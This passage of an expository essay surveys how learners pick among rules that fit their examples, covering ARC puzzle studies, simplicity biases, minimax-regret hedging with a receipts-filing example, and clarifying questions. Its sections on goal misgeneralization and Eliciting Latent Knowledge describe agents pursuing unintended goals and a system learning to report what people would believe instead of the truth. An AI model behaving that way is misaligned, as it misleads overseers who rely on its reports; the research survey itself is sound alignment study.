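Unintended rules also led to many wrong answers. A rule that fitted every demonstration but was not the intended one accompanied 52 per cent of o3's wrong grids, 25 per cent of Gemini's and 21 per cent of Claude's. LeGris and colleagues found far fewer such rules, but they studied other models on a harder set of puzzles, and their search stayed close to the intended program, so it would miss a rule like Gemini's.

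A model's choice of rule also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. When they gave the models pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the rule.

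### Newer models

By 2026, the strongest models were solving nearly all the puzzles in the original corpus. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether such models could also use a puzzle's rule in other ways. After seeing the demonstrations, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

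GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84 to 89 per cent of the usual test grids right. These and two other models passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of puzzles. Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five on only 59 per cent of puzzles. But the models also often gave answers that contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests 1 to 8 per cent of the time.

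Even the people who write programs for these puzzles can extend a rule in different ways. In one puzzle, every grid has three columns, and each row contains one grey cell whose position determines the colour of the whole row. One program that generates further examples keeps to three columns. Another allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions and chooses the colour by which region contains the grey cell. Both programs fit the demonstrations. Beger and colleagues preferred the three-column version because a solver would have little reason to infer the other, so the correct answer in their tests depends partly on that judgement.

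In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate open model they tested, solved at least one test grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. It may have used a rule that worked on only some grids, or made mistakes applying the right one.

An experiment with a much smaller network suggests that the number of demonstrations matters. Mondorf and colleagues trained the network from scratch on the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten grids for 2 per cent of the puzzles, and with 24 it did so for 58 per cent. The extra demonstrations eliminate more wrong rules, but they also give the network eight times as much training data, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

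A model may also choose a rule because it is familiar. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two 2026 models playing unfamiliar games repeatedly explained the mechanics by comparing them to games they already knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. An explanation based on Tetris is short in a language that has a word for Tetris, even if the explanation is wrong.

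### Why training favours some functions

A large network can represent a vast number of functions that fit its training examples, but most of them would be useless on new cases. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied why training tends to find the useful ones in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They used networks that take seven bits as input and output yes or no, which gives 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions.

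The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions the networks computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, much as in Solomonoff's prior. One possible explanation is that a simple function leaves many weights free to vary without changing any answer, so many settings produce it.

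The number of functions also roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while the probability of each one roughly halves. These effects cancel, so the network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as another.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias toward simple functions matters by weakening it. They drew the initial weights from a wider range, which made complex functions more common, and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. There were 2^64 functions that fitted those 64 inputs perfectly. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs. They usually found functions more complex than the target, while the networks with the stronger bias usually found simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. The bias is therefore useful only if the rule a network needs to learn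 is simple in the same sense.

The length of a rule's shortest formula predicts how easily a network learns it better in some logical languages than in others. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) trained small networks on all 65,536 ways of grouping objects with four yes-or-no features, and compared how hard each grouping was to learn with the length of its shortest formula in 358 languages that used different logical operators. Networks generally learned groupings with shorter formulas faster. This relationship was weaker for languages with a single operator for "exactly one of these two", which have short formulas for groupings like Shepard's type VI, the one his participants found hardest.

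Training data can also change which strategy a network uses in context. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a fixed collection of tasks, such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a few draws. A network can memorise the urns in its training set and assume that each new urn is one of them, or learn a general method that works for any urn. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns but becomes more complex as their number grows. The networks tended to use the general method when there were more urns, though some later switched to memorising after enough training. A formula that weighed accuracy against complexity predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

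### The coin at the end of the level

A video game called CoinRun first drew attention to which rule a trained agent picks when more than one fits its training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to run and jump through levels that always had a coin at the far right. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

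They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The agent failed even though the reward was correct. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common, because the two rules led to different behavior in those levels.

The agent may have chosen "go right" for some reason other than its simplicity, as later work on another of their experiments suggests. In that experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze seemed to prefer a yellow gem to a red line, matching colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than a thousand agents on a simplified version. They traced the preference to the colour channel that an agent used to detect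 its goal, and found that this choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference. We therefore can't infer which rule a particular agent has learned from an average bias towards simple functions.

Goal misgeneralization can also happen with examples in a prompt. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model, examples of working out sums with two unknowns by first asking for their values. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a pointless question, such as what 6 was. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". The opposite mistake seems more typical of ordinary use. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask for clarification.

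In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) concentrated training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The agent then trains more on levels with the coin in an unusual place, even if those levels are rare. In simple grid worlds, agents trained this way were more likely to learn the intended goal than agents trained on randomly chosen levels, although the methods did not always work. They can work only if levels that distinguish the two goals are available and someone can score them correctly.

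### What is true, or what a person would believe?

Sometimes no one can provide that score. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what its cameras will show. Its owners want it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", so they train it on cases that people have labelled. Two rules fit the labels:

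| Situation | "Say what is true" | "Say what a person watching the video would believe" |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has taken it and the stand is empty | No | No |
| A thief has taken it and put a picture of it in front of the camera | No | Yes |

The owners could stage the third situation and label it correctly, which would eliminate the rule about a person watching the video. But "say what our best-informed experts would believe" would still fit. This rule differs from the truth only where the experts are mistaken, and the experts cannot reliably label those cases. A designer who suspects that an agent has learned "go right" can move the coin, but here nobody knows which situations would distinguish the experts' beliefs from the truth.

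A preference for simplicity would help if the truthful rule were simpler, and it may well be. A system that predicts the world well probably represents whether the diamond is there, so it only has to report it. To report a person's belief, it also has to work out what the person can see and how they will interpret it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple formula, fitted to a model's internal activity on prompts without "Bob", could often recover the correct answer on prompts with the name.

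But the system may not represent the world in human terms. If its account of the vault uses physical concepts that people lack, it needs a translation from those concepts to "the diamond is there". The translation could grow longer as the system's knowledge grows, while a description of how people form beliefs stays about the same length. A language model has also been trained extensively to predict what people will say, so it may need to learn little more to report what they would believe. Christiano and colleagues considered penalties for complexity and for computing time, and for each they described a situation in which the penalty would favour the wrong rule.

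Mistakes in the labels make a learner more likely to pick the rule about beliefs over the truthful rule. Suppose the learner allows for one random error in a hundred labels. Each time a person confidently gives a wrong label, the rule about beliefs predicts it with probability 0.99 and the truthful rule with probability 0.01. That shifts the odds towards the rule about beliefs by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits. Ten such mistakes in a thousand labels amount to 66 bits, so the truthful rule would have to be at least that much shorter to remain more probable.

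In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this problem by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models usually became more accurate than their labellers, so they did not simply learn to predict the labellers' mistakes. But they copied some of the errors, and did worse than when they were trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than these models imitated weaker models' errors, because the text they learn from contains so many examples of what people believe.

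## How can a learner act without settling on one rule?

When nobody can supply the example that would expose a wrong rule, a learner can still limit the damage by hedging between the candidate rules.

Suppose the assistant who filed three receipts from 2025 now gets a pile dated January to March 2026. Rule A, filing by calendar year, is the simplest rule that fits, and the assistant gives it probability p. Rule B, filing by tax year, has probability 1 − p. Filing the pile by the rule the client meant is worth 10 to the client. Filing it by the other rule is worth −50, because the tax return will be wrong. The assistant can also put the pile in a separate folder with the dates on the front. This is worth 6 under either rule, because it leaves the client a few minutes' work to do later.

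| Action | Client means A | Client means B | Average at p = 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File by calendar year | 10 | −50 | −8 | 60 |
| File by tax year | −50 | 10 | −32 | 60 |
| Separate folder | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

At p = 0.7, filing by calendar year is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 on average, so the assistant should use the folder even though rule A is probably right. Filing by calendar year beats the folder only if 10p − 50(1 − p) is more than 6, which means that p must exceed 56/60, or about 0.93. In general, the threshold is:

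p > (value of caution + cost of error) / (value of success + cost of error)

The odds at this threshold are 14 to 1. If the assistant takes its odds from description lengths, rule A has to be at least 3.8 bits shorter than rule B before acting on it makes sense. The one-bit lead of "Do. Oliver" in the made-up language would not be enough. The required lead grows slowly with the stakes. If the loss from an error were 5,000 instead of 50, it would be 10.3 bits.

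The last column of the table doesn't depend on p. If the client means B, filing by calendar year brings −50 when 10 was possible, a regret of 60. The folder's regret is 4 under either rule. A learner using the *minimax regret* criterion picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is the folder.

Minimax regret doesn't depend on p, which matters because p can depend on the rule language. In the language with no word for "tax year", the calendar rule was about 365 times as probable as the tax rule. That makes p about 0.997 and filing by calendar year worth 9.8 on average, so an assistant that averages would file that way. With a word for "tax year" in the language, p is about a half and the same assistant would use the folder. Minimax regret chooses the folder in both languages, as long as the assistant has thought of both rules.

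### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it needs besides a list of candidate rules |
|---|---|
| Act only where all the rules agree | Nothing more |
| Average over the rules | Probabilities, and payoffs on a common scale |
| Maximise the worst case | Payoffs on a common scale with a common zero |
| Minimise the largest regret | Payoffs on a common scale |

An assistant that acts only where the rules agree would file everything dated from 6 April to 31 December and set aside the rest. The two rules disagree on 95 days of the year, so it would file about three quarters of the receipts if they arrived evenly. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to causal models that fit the same observations but may differ about the effects of an intervention. It looks for the cheapest intervention on which two models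 disagree. The models agree on any cheaper intervention, so it doesn't matter there which one is right.

Averaging over possible reward functions takes the size of possible losses into account, but it ignores uncertainty when possible gains offset those losses. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that maximising the average over several reward functions is the same as planning with their mean. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can reach its goal faster by crossing a tile whose reward is very uncertain, with a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. Crossing is worth 8.0 on average and going around is worth 5.2, so an agent that uses the average will cross. If it instead subtracts two standard deviations from its estimates, a number someone has to choose, the value of crossing falls to 2.7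 and the agent goes around.

*Maximin* means choosing the action with the best worst case. In the receipts example that action is the folder, which never brings less than 6, while either way of filing can bring −50. But the choice depends on where zero is under each rule, and behaviour often doesn't reveal that. Adding 100 to every payoff under rule B doesn't change which action is best if the client means B. Yet filing by calendar year then brings at least 10, while the folder can still bring only 6, so maximin switches to filing by calendar year. The regrets stay at 60 for filing by calendar year and 4 for the folder.

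Minimax regret instead depends on the scale of the payoffs under each rule. If one divides the original payoffs under rule B by 20, the largest regret from filing by calendar year is 3, less than the 4 for the folder.

The scale of rewards is a serious difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning. If a reward function makes someone's behaviour optimal, so does the same function multiplied by a thousand, which makes every regret a thousand times as large. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that the largest regret is infinite for every policy unless one first limits the rewards. A common choice is to allow only rewards between −1 and 1, but it isn't clear why those limits are better than others.

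A learner can average over all the rewards within such limits, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving each reward equal weight can make some behaviours more probable than others before the learner has seen any demonstration. They construct a prior without this bias and work out the average of all the reward functions that fit. If the person behaves optimally, the average gives 1 to whatever the person did in each situation and 0 to anything else. If the person is noisily rational, the average is the logarithm of how often the person takes each action.

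Both results were also among the reward functions that fit the tea drinker's behaviour without revealing anything more about her wishes. An agent that hedges over every reward function with no idea which are plausible therefore ends up imitating the demonstrator. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the new environment reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right. Their agent still tried to take the same actions as the demonstrator in the same squares.

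### Deciding without accepting a theory

Governments and doctors also have to act when several theories fit the evidence. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski argues that they can do so without accepting a single theory. They can list the theories that the data and credible assumptions leave open, estimate how well each policy would do under each theory, and compare policies by average welfare, maximin or minimax regret. The policy they choose will be reasonable rather than optimal, since nobody can identify the optimal policy without knowing which theory is true.

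Manski has applied this approach to climate policy, among other problems. Researchers have several dozen climate models and no agreed way to pick the best one, so they usually combine the results into a single forecast. In 2021, Manski and two colleagues kept the models separate, treated each as possibly correct, and used minimax regret to balance the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

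Manski objects to Occam's razor partly because "simplicity" is vague and he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more often true. His stronger objection, which would hold even if they were, is that people who recommend the razor don't ask whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions. The economist Milton Friedman, for example, told scientists to pick one hypothesis by criteria he admitted were partly arbitrary, but did not explain why they had to pick one. Manski makes a related complaint about medicine, where the convention is to keep the old treatment unless a trial passes a statistical test. The test limits the chance of one kind of error to 5 per cent but does not account for how much patients lose from either kind.

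The receipts example supports him, but it begins with a list of two rules, which a learner with a few demonstrations doesn't get.

In many of Manski's medical examples, the unknown is a number with limits, such as a survival rate between 0 and 1. When an outcome could be any number, he finds that the results of patients who received a treatment put no limits on the average result if everyone received it. Rules have no such limits either. In the toy language where *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 gave 7, the rules 3*a* + 1, 2*a* + 3 and *a* + 5 all fit, and so do versions of each that add any multiple of *b*. All of these rules agree only on the demonstrated input, so a learner that waited for complete agreement could never do anything new. If the list may contain every reward function and its negative, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, caution can't bring the largest regret below half of the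 worst possible.

So a hedging learner has to shorten its list of candidate rules. Manski would keep the credible theories, but he concedes that credibility may be impossible to define and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition is circular. On Goodman's colour puzzle, he suggests that a scientist who understands the physics of light could reasonably find "stays green" credible and "turns blue" not. That scientist would be using background knowledge to rule out a theory, where others would use simplicity. Still, hedging makes the learner's task easier, because the learner needs only a list that contains the intended rule and leaves out the absurd ones, and doesn't have to rank the rules that remain.

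### How one absurd rule can stop everything

A single implausible rule can decide what a worst-case method chooses. Suppose the assistant adds rule C, under which the receipts are evidence in a court case and moving them anywhere is worth −200. Leaving them on the desk is worth 0 under every rule. The worst result from using the folder is now −200 and the worst from leaving the pile alone is 0, so maximin leaves it alone. Minimax regret does the same, since the folder's largest regret is 200 and that of doing nothing is 10. Neither method uses probabilities, so both would make the same choice even if rule C had a probability of one in a billion. An assistant that averages over the three rules would prefer the folder to doing nothing unless rule C's probability were above 2.9 per cent.

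Maximin also has trouble with rules under which every action goes badly. If the assistant considers a rule D under which every action scores −1,000, then every action has the same worst case and maximin can't choose between them. Rule D doesn't affect minimax regret, because no action does better than any other under it.

The same difference appears when designers train an agent for the worst case over situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an agent trained to maximise its worst score can still learn the wrong goal if the best possible score in some situations is low. They also prove that an agent within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret will be within that margin of the best score on any mix of the levels in its training environment. In one of their mazes, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Agents given ordinary training tended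 to go to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, unless it was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the levels. With training that seeks out high-regret levels, 1 per cent was enough. Such training worked less well in a task with keys and chests, where one version of it did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible scores badly.

In the mazes, the uncertainty was about which levels the agents would face. The assistant is instead uncertain about which rule is right, and it couldn't find out by practicing on more winter receipts.

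A learner can exclude absurd rules by dropping any rule below some probability. The right cut-off depends on the stakes. Ignoring a rule with a probability of one in a thousand adds 0.2 to the expected loss if the loss when that rule is correct is 200, and 1,000 if it is a million. The cut-off also depends on where the probabilities come from. Suppose the assistant bases them on description length and drops every rule less than a hundredth as probable as the simplest, which means any rule more than 6.6 bits longer. In the language without a word for "tax year", the tax rule is 8.5 bits longer, so only the calendar rule is left. An assistant using minimax regret then files the winter receipts by calendar year and calculates its regret as zero.

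A simplicity prior is therefore safer as a cut-off than as a way of choosing a single rule. Differences of one or two bits no longer affect the result, but a missing word can still exclude the intended rule. The assistant can reduce this risk by setting a generous cut-off and using other evidence, such as which rules people commonly use for receipts, to decide which rules to add or remove.

### Ground the designer never considered

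Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied worst-case planning to reward functions that people write themselves. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function with maps of dirt, grass and targets in mind, and doesn't consider that the robot might encounter lava. A robot that follows the function as written may drive through the lava.

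Their alternative, *inverse reward design*, treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she is likely to write a function that works well in the environment she had in mind:

P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

A higher β means the robot assumes Alice is better at writing reward functions. The training maps contain no lava, so no value for lava would have changed the robot's behaviour there. The relative odds of functions that punish lava severely and functions that ignore it therefore stay the same as under the prior. The robot samples reward functions that could be the true one and takes the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

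The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The researchers measured how often the robot's path touched lava, which made up 5 per cent of the ground in the test maps. Worst-case planning made this much rarer in the simple versions, where the robot could identify each type of ground. It also worked when the robot had 50 raw measurements for each square and nothing that identified lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar types.

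In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. Alice's function relied on one sensor, but a function that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

Deciding which option to score as zero caused the same trouble as in the receipts example. If one option is worth zero under every function, the robot will choose another only when it is better under every function in the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each path with what the robot would have encountered in training. They thought this worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and expected the best reference point to vary.

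They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than over the whole path. This was because their sample was only an approximation, and taking the worst case over the whole path worked only if a single sampled function was pessimistic about every kind of ground at once.

The robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar, and the researchers acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true function. For example, if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue levels, probably no simple weighting of the three numbers would match what Alice wants, and planning for the worst case among the wrong functions would offer little protection.

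### Teaching a network to find the alternatives

A robot that scores terrain with a weighted sum can get alternative rules by sampling other weights. A learner that uses a neural network first has to find the rules to hedge between. Training several networks and averaging their answers often fails, because the networks tend to learn the same simple rule.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled examples, but the training also pushes the heads to give unrelated answers on unlabelled examples like those the network will face later. Suppose all the labelled photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background, so they will label a cow on sand differently. The training favours unrelated answers over opposite ones because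 a head could produce opposite answers by using the same features as another head and reversing its output.

They tested this method, DivDis, on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the combination of bird and background that each model handled worst, an ordinary pair of networks had an accuracy of 34.8 per cent, and DivDis with two heads had an accuracy of 82.4 per cent. DivDis picked the better head using labels for 16 photographs on which the heads disagreed most. In a related comparison, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two other methods with 128 labels.

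In a test on tumour images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled examples, DivDis got 90.4 per cent right, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best other method. It did less well on photographs of celebrities, where it scored 55.0 per cent for the worst group. A method that used extra labels to tune its settings scored 81.1 per cent, but its score fell to 40.6 per cent without them.

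DivDis ends by choosing one head, so it needs someone to provide labels. Until it has those labels, a system could act only where the heads agree. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) instead uses a few examples to shift weight between heads, without retraining the network or discarding any heads.

Training the heads to disagree requires an assumption about how often the rules disagree. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out that DivDis works best when two rules give different answers on about half of the new cases. A similar method, D-BAT, works best when they differ on all of them. The two filing rules differ on 26 per cent of days, so neither assumption would fit.

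Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, assumes only a minimum rate of disagreement between the heads. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the cases where they already disagree most, and leaves the other cases alone. Daniels and colleagues varied the true rate from 10 to 100 per cent on six sets of images and text. With the minimum set to 10 per cent, ACE did best when the true rate was 10 per cent and less well as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50 per cent, it did best at rates of 50 per cent or more and poorly below that. Whoever sets the minimum therefore supplies prior knowledge about the rules, even without knowing what they are.

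Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, keep several models and average their predictions. They studied image classifiers that adjust to new, unlabelled pictures by becoming more confident in their own predictions. Five runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with nearly the same confidence score, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. The run with the best score had the second-lowest accuracy. Keeping several versions and pushing them to differ improved accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points over existing methods, a much smaller gain than DivDis got on the birds by choosing between heads. Averaging good and bad rules usually works better than using a bad one, but it may still work much worse than using the right one.

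### When the right rule is missing, or no action is safe

Hedging is reliable only when the intended rule is among those the learner has considered. Manski acknowledges that decision theory addresses only the possibilities the decision maker has thought of. Suppose the client files receipts by the year the bill was paid. A receipt dated 20 December 2025 for a bill paid in January 2026 then belongs in the 2026 folder. The assistant's two rules would both put it in 2025, so an assistant that acts whenever they agree will confidently misfile it.

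The separate folder works better against such surprises because the client can move its contents whatever the intended rule turns out to be. An assistant can't calculate its regret under a rule it hasn't thought of, but it can often tell which of its actions would be easy to undo.

What counts as cautious also depends on what would happen without the learner. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose measuring an agent against the *baseline value*, or how well things would go if nobody deployed it. If the client would otherwise have filed the winter receipts correctly at a net benefit of 8, getting 6 by using the folder is a small loss. They argue that the worst possible value is a poor yardstick because it describes what a capable agent trying to do harm would achieve, while the usual worry is about an agent with a mistaken goal. They instead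 compare a loss with the drop from the baseline to a course of events unrelated to what people want. By that measure, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm but doesn't cause a catastrophe.

Sometimes no cautious option is available. Suppose the tax return is due tonight, the folder is no longer an option, and leaving the receipts out is worth −20 under either rule. The methods now lead to different choices. At p = 0.7, filing by calendar year is worth −8 on average, so an assistant that maximizes average value does that. An assistant that uses minimax regret leaves the receipts out, because its largest regret is then 30 instead of 60. If the receipts have to go in, both ways of filing have a largest regret of 60, and the assistant can only use the probabilities to choose between them.

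When there are many cases, dividing them between the rules can help. Manski shows that a health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better can minimise the largest regret by giving each treatment to some patients. With the payoffs in the receipts example, an even split would reduce the largest regret from 60 to 30. But this assumes that each case adds separately to the total payoff, as each patient does. A tax return with half its receipts in the wrong year may be as bad as one with all of them in the wrong year, so an assistant with no time to ask the client has to file by the more probable rule.

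## When should a learner ask, and what should it ask?

If the client is within reach, the assistant with the winter receipts has a further option besides the two filing rules and the separate folder. It can ask which rule the client meant. Decision theorists work out what a question is worth by comparing how well the learner can expect to do after hearing the answer with how well it can expect to do without it:

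value of asking = average, over the possible answers, of the best expected payoff after that answer − best expected payoff now

Filing by the right rule was worth 10 to the client, filing by the wrong one was worth −50, and using the folder was worth 6. If the assistant gives the calendar rule a probability of 0.7, its best choice without asking is the folder. A reliable answer would raise the payoff from 6 to 10, so asking is worth 4. At a probability of 0.99, filing by calendar year without asking brings 9.4 on average, so asking is worth only 0.6. The assistant should ask when the expected gain is greater than the value of the client's time and attention that the question would take.

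A question is less valuable when the learner has a good cautious option. If the receipts had to go into tonight's tax return and the learner couldn't use the folder, filing by calendar year at p = 0.7 would yield −8 on average, and the same question would be worth 18. If one answer settles how to file ten such piles, the question is worth ten times as much and still interrupts the client only once.

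People sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose the client answers wrongly one time in ten, whichever rule is right. At p = 0.7, the answer "calendar year" raises the probability of that rule to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. This is just above the 0.93 needed to act on it, so the assistant files by calendar year. The answer "tax year" raises the probability of the tax rule only to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, so the assistant still uses the folder. The average payoff is 6.84, and the question is worth 0.84 instead of the 4 it would be worth if the client always answered correctly.

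| | Answer always right | Answer right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 4 | 0.84 |
| p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.11 |

At p = 0.7, asking the question gains nothing if the client is right fewer than six times in seven, because the assistant would use the folder whatever the client said.

### Finding a question that separates the rules

The assistant may not be able to ask "which rule did you mean?", because the client may never have put the rule into words. It can instead pick a receipt and ask which folder it belongs in. The answer helps only if the candidate rules disagree about that receipt. Suppose there are four of them:

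| Candidate rule | Probability | Receipt of 12 February 2026, paid that day | Receipt of 20 December 2025, paid in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year of the receipt | 0.4 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Tax year | 0.3 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Year of payment | 0.2 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Everything in the 2025 folder | 0.1 | 2025 | 2025 |

If the assistant asks about the February receipt, the answer has a 60 per cent chance of being "2026", which would eliminate rules with a total probability of 0.4, and a 40 per cent chance of being "2025", which would eliminate 0.6. On average the question eliminates 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The average for the December receipt is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the February receipt is the better one to ask about. A question about a receipt from last August would eliminate nothing.

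A closely related measure comes from Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, who score a question by the *entropy* of its answer, or how hard the answer is to predict:

entropy = −sum over answers of P(answer) × log₂ P(answer)

The February question scores 0.97 bits and the December question 0.72. If each rule determines the answer to each question, hearing an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty about the rule by that many bits, so the learner should ask the question whose answer it is least sure of. This fails if the person answers at random, because the answers are hard to predict but reveal nothing about the rule. Finding the plan that needs the fewest questions in the worst case is computationally intractable in general, so Tiwari and colleagues choose one question at a time.

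The assistant doesn't have to identify the rule exactly. Suppose the client paid every bill in the winter pile on the date of its receipt. The February question would then settle the whole pile, even though two rules would remain possible, because both agree on everything in it. With the payoffs above, that question is worth 4, while the December question is worth only 0.8. The answer to the December question would be "2025" four times in five, which would leave the two folders equally probable for the pile, so the assistant would still set the pile aside. After the February answer, asking more questions to narrow the rules to one would gain nothing more for this pile.

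### Software that decides when to ask

In programming by example, users have a strong reason to want the learner to ask questions. Excel's Flash Fill shows its results and relies on the user to notice mistakes, but the Excel author John Walkenbach warned that many users would glance at a few filled cells and assume the rest were right.

Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, built a component that searches the candidate programs for useful questions. For each possible answer to a question, it finds the highest-ranked program that would remain, then scores the question by the lowest-ranked of these programs. A question therefore scores well only if every answer is plausible. If no question scores above a set threshold, the software stops asking and uses its top-ranked program.

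They tested this on 457 text-editing tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Only two tasks ended with a wrong program. In 113 tasks, the software asked one to four questions after it already had the right program. Compared with reading down the column until something looks wrong, answering questions left the user fewer rows to check in 113 tasks, more in 71 and the same number in 273. The threshold was the average score on these same tasks, so it might work less well on others.

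Tiwari and colleagues ran a larger simulation with 791 tasks and counted two kinds of mistake. The software could ask about a row it already got right (a needless question), or fail to ask when it should have and leave the user to find the error (a missed question).

| Rows the software considers asking about | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the user finds every error | 0 | 4,840 |
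| A random sample, or all of them if there are few | 5,082 | 3 |
| A selection of rows that differ in input and output | 783 | 139 |
| A selection of rows that differ in output | 276 | 193 |

Comparing outputs works because the candidate programs often disagree about rows whose output looks odd. With this method, 409 of the tasks needed at most one round, compared with 11 when the user had to find the errors.

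The best row of the table depends on how much harm needless and missed questions do. A needless question takes only a moment to answer, but Tiwari and colleagues expect it to irritate people and make them trust the software less. A missed question may leave someone with a wrong program and no reason to suspect it. A user might accept 193 missed questions to avoid 500 needless ones for a mailing list, but probably not for a payroll.

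### Outputs, programs or descriptions

Simulated users never misread a question. To see how real users cope, Mayer, Soares and colleagues asked 29 people to extract data from three files: a list of banks, a page of search results and a laboratory log (*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, 2015). In one task, each person used a basic interface to highlight examples and look at the result. In another, they could also read an English version of the software's program and swap parts of it for alternatives. In a third, the software pointed to a place where two of its leading candidate programs gave different results and asked which text to highlight, if any.

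People made fewer errors when the software asked questions, and took no longer. They also seemed to make fewer errors when they could read the program, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. But only 13 of the 29 opened the program, compared with 27 who used the questions, and they rated the questions as more useful (5.4 out of 7, against 4.2). One reason may be that users have to decide to read a program, while questions appear on their own. More than 50 other people quit the study before the end, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

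Programmers can benefit more from seeing the program. In *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017), 32 developers guided a synthesizer towards programs such as one that finds the most frequent word in a text. One group could respond to a wrong program only by giving another example, a second only by marking parts of the program to keep or remove, and a third in either way.

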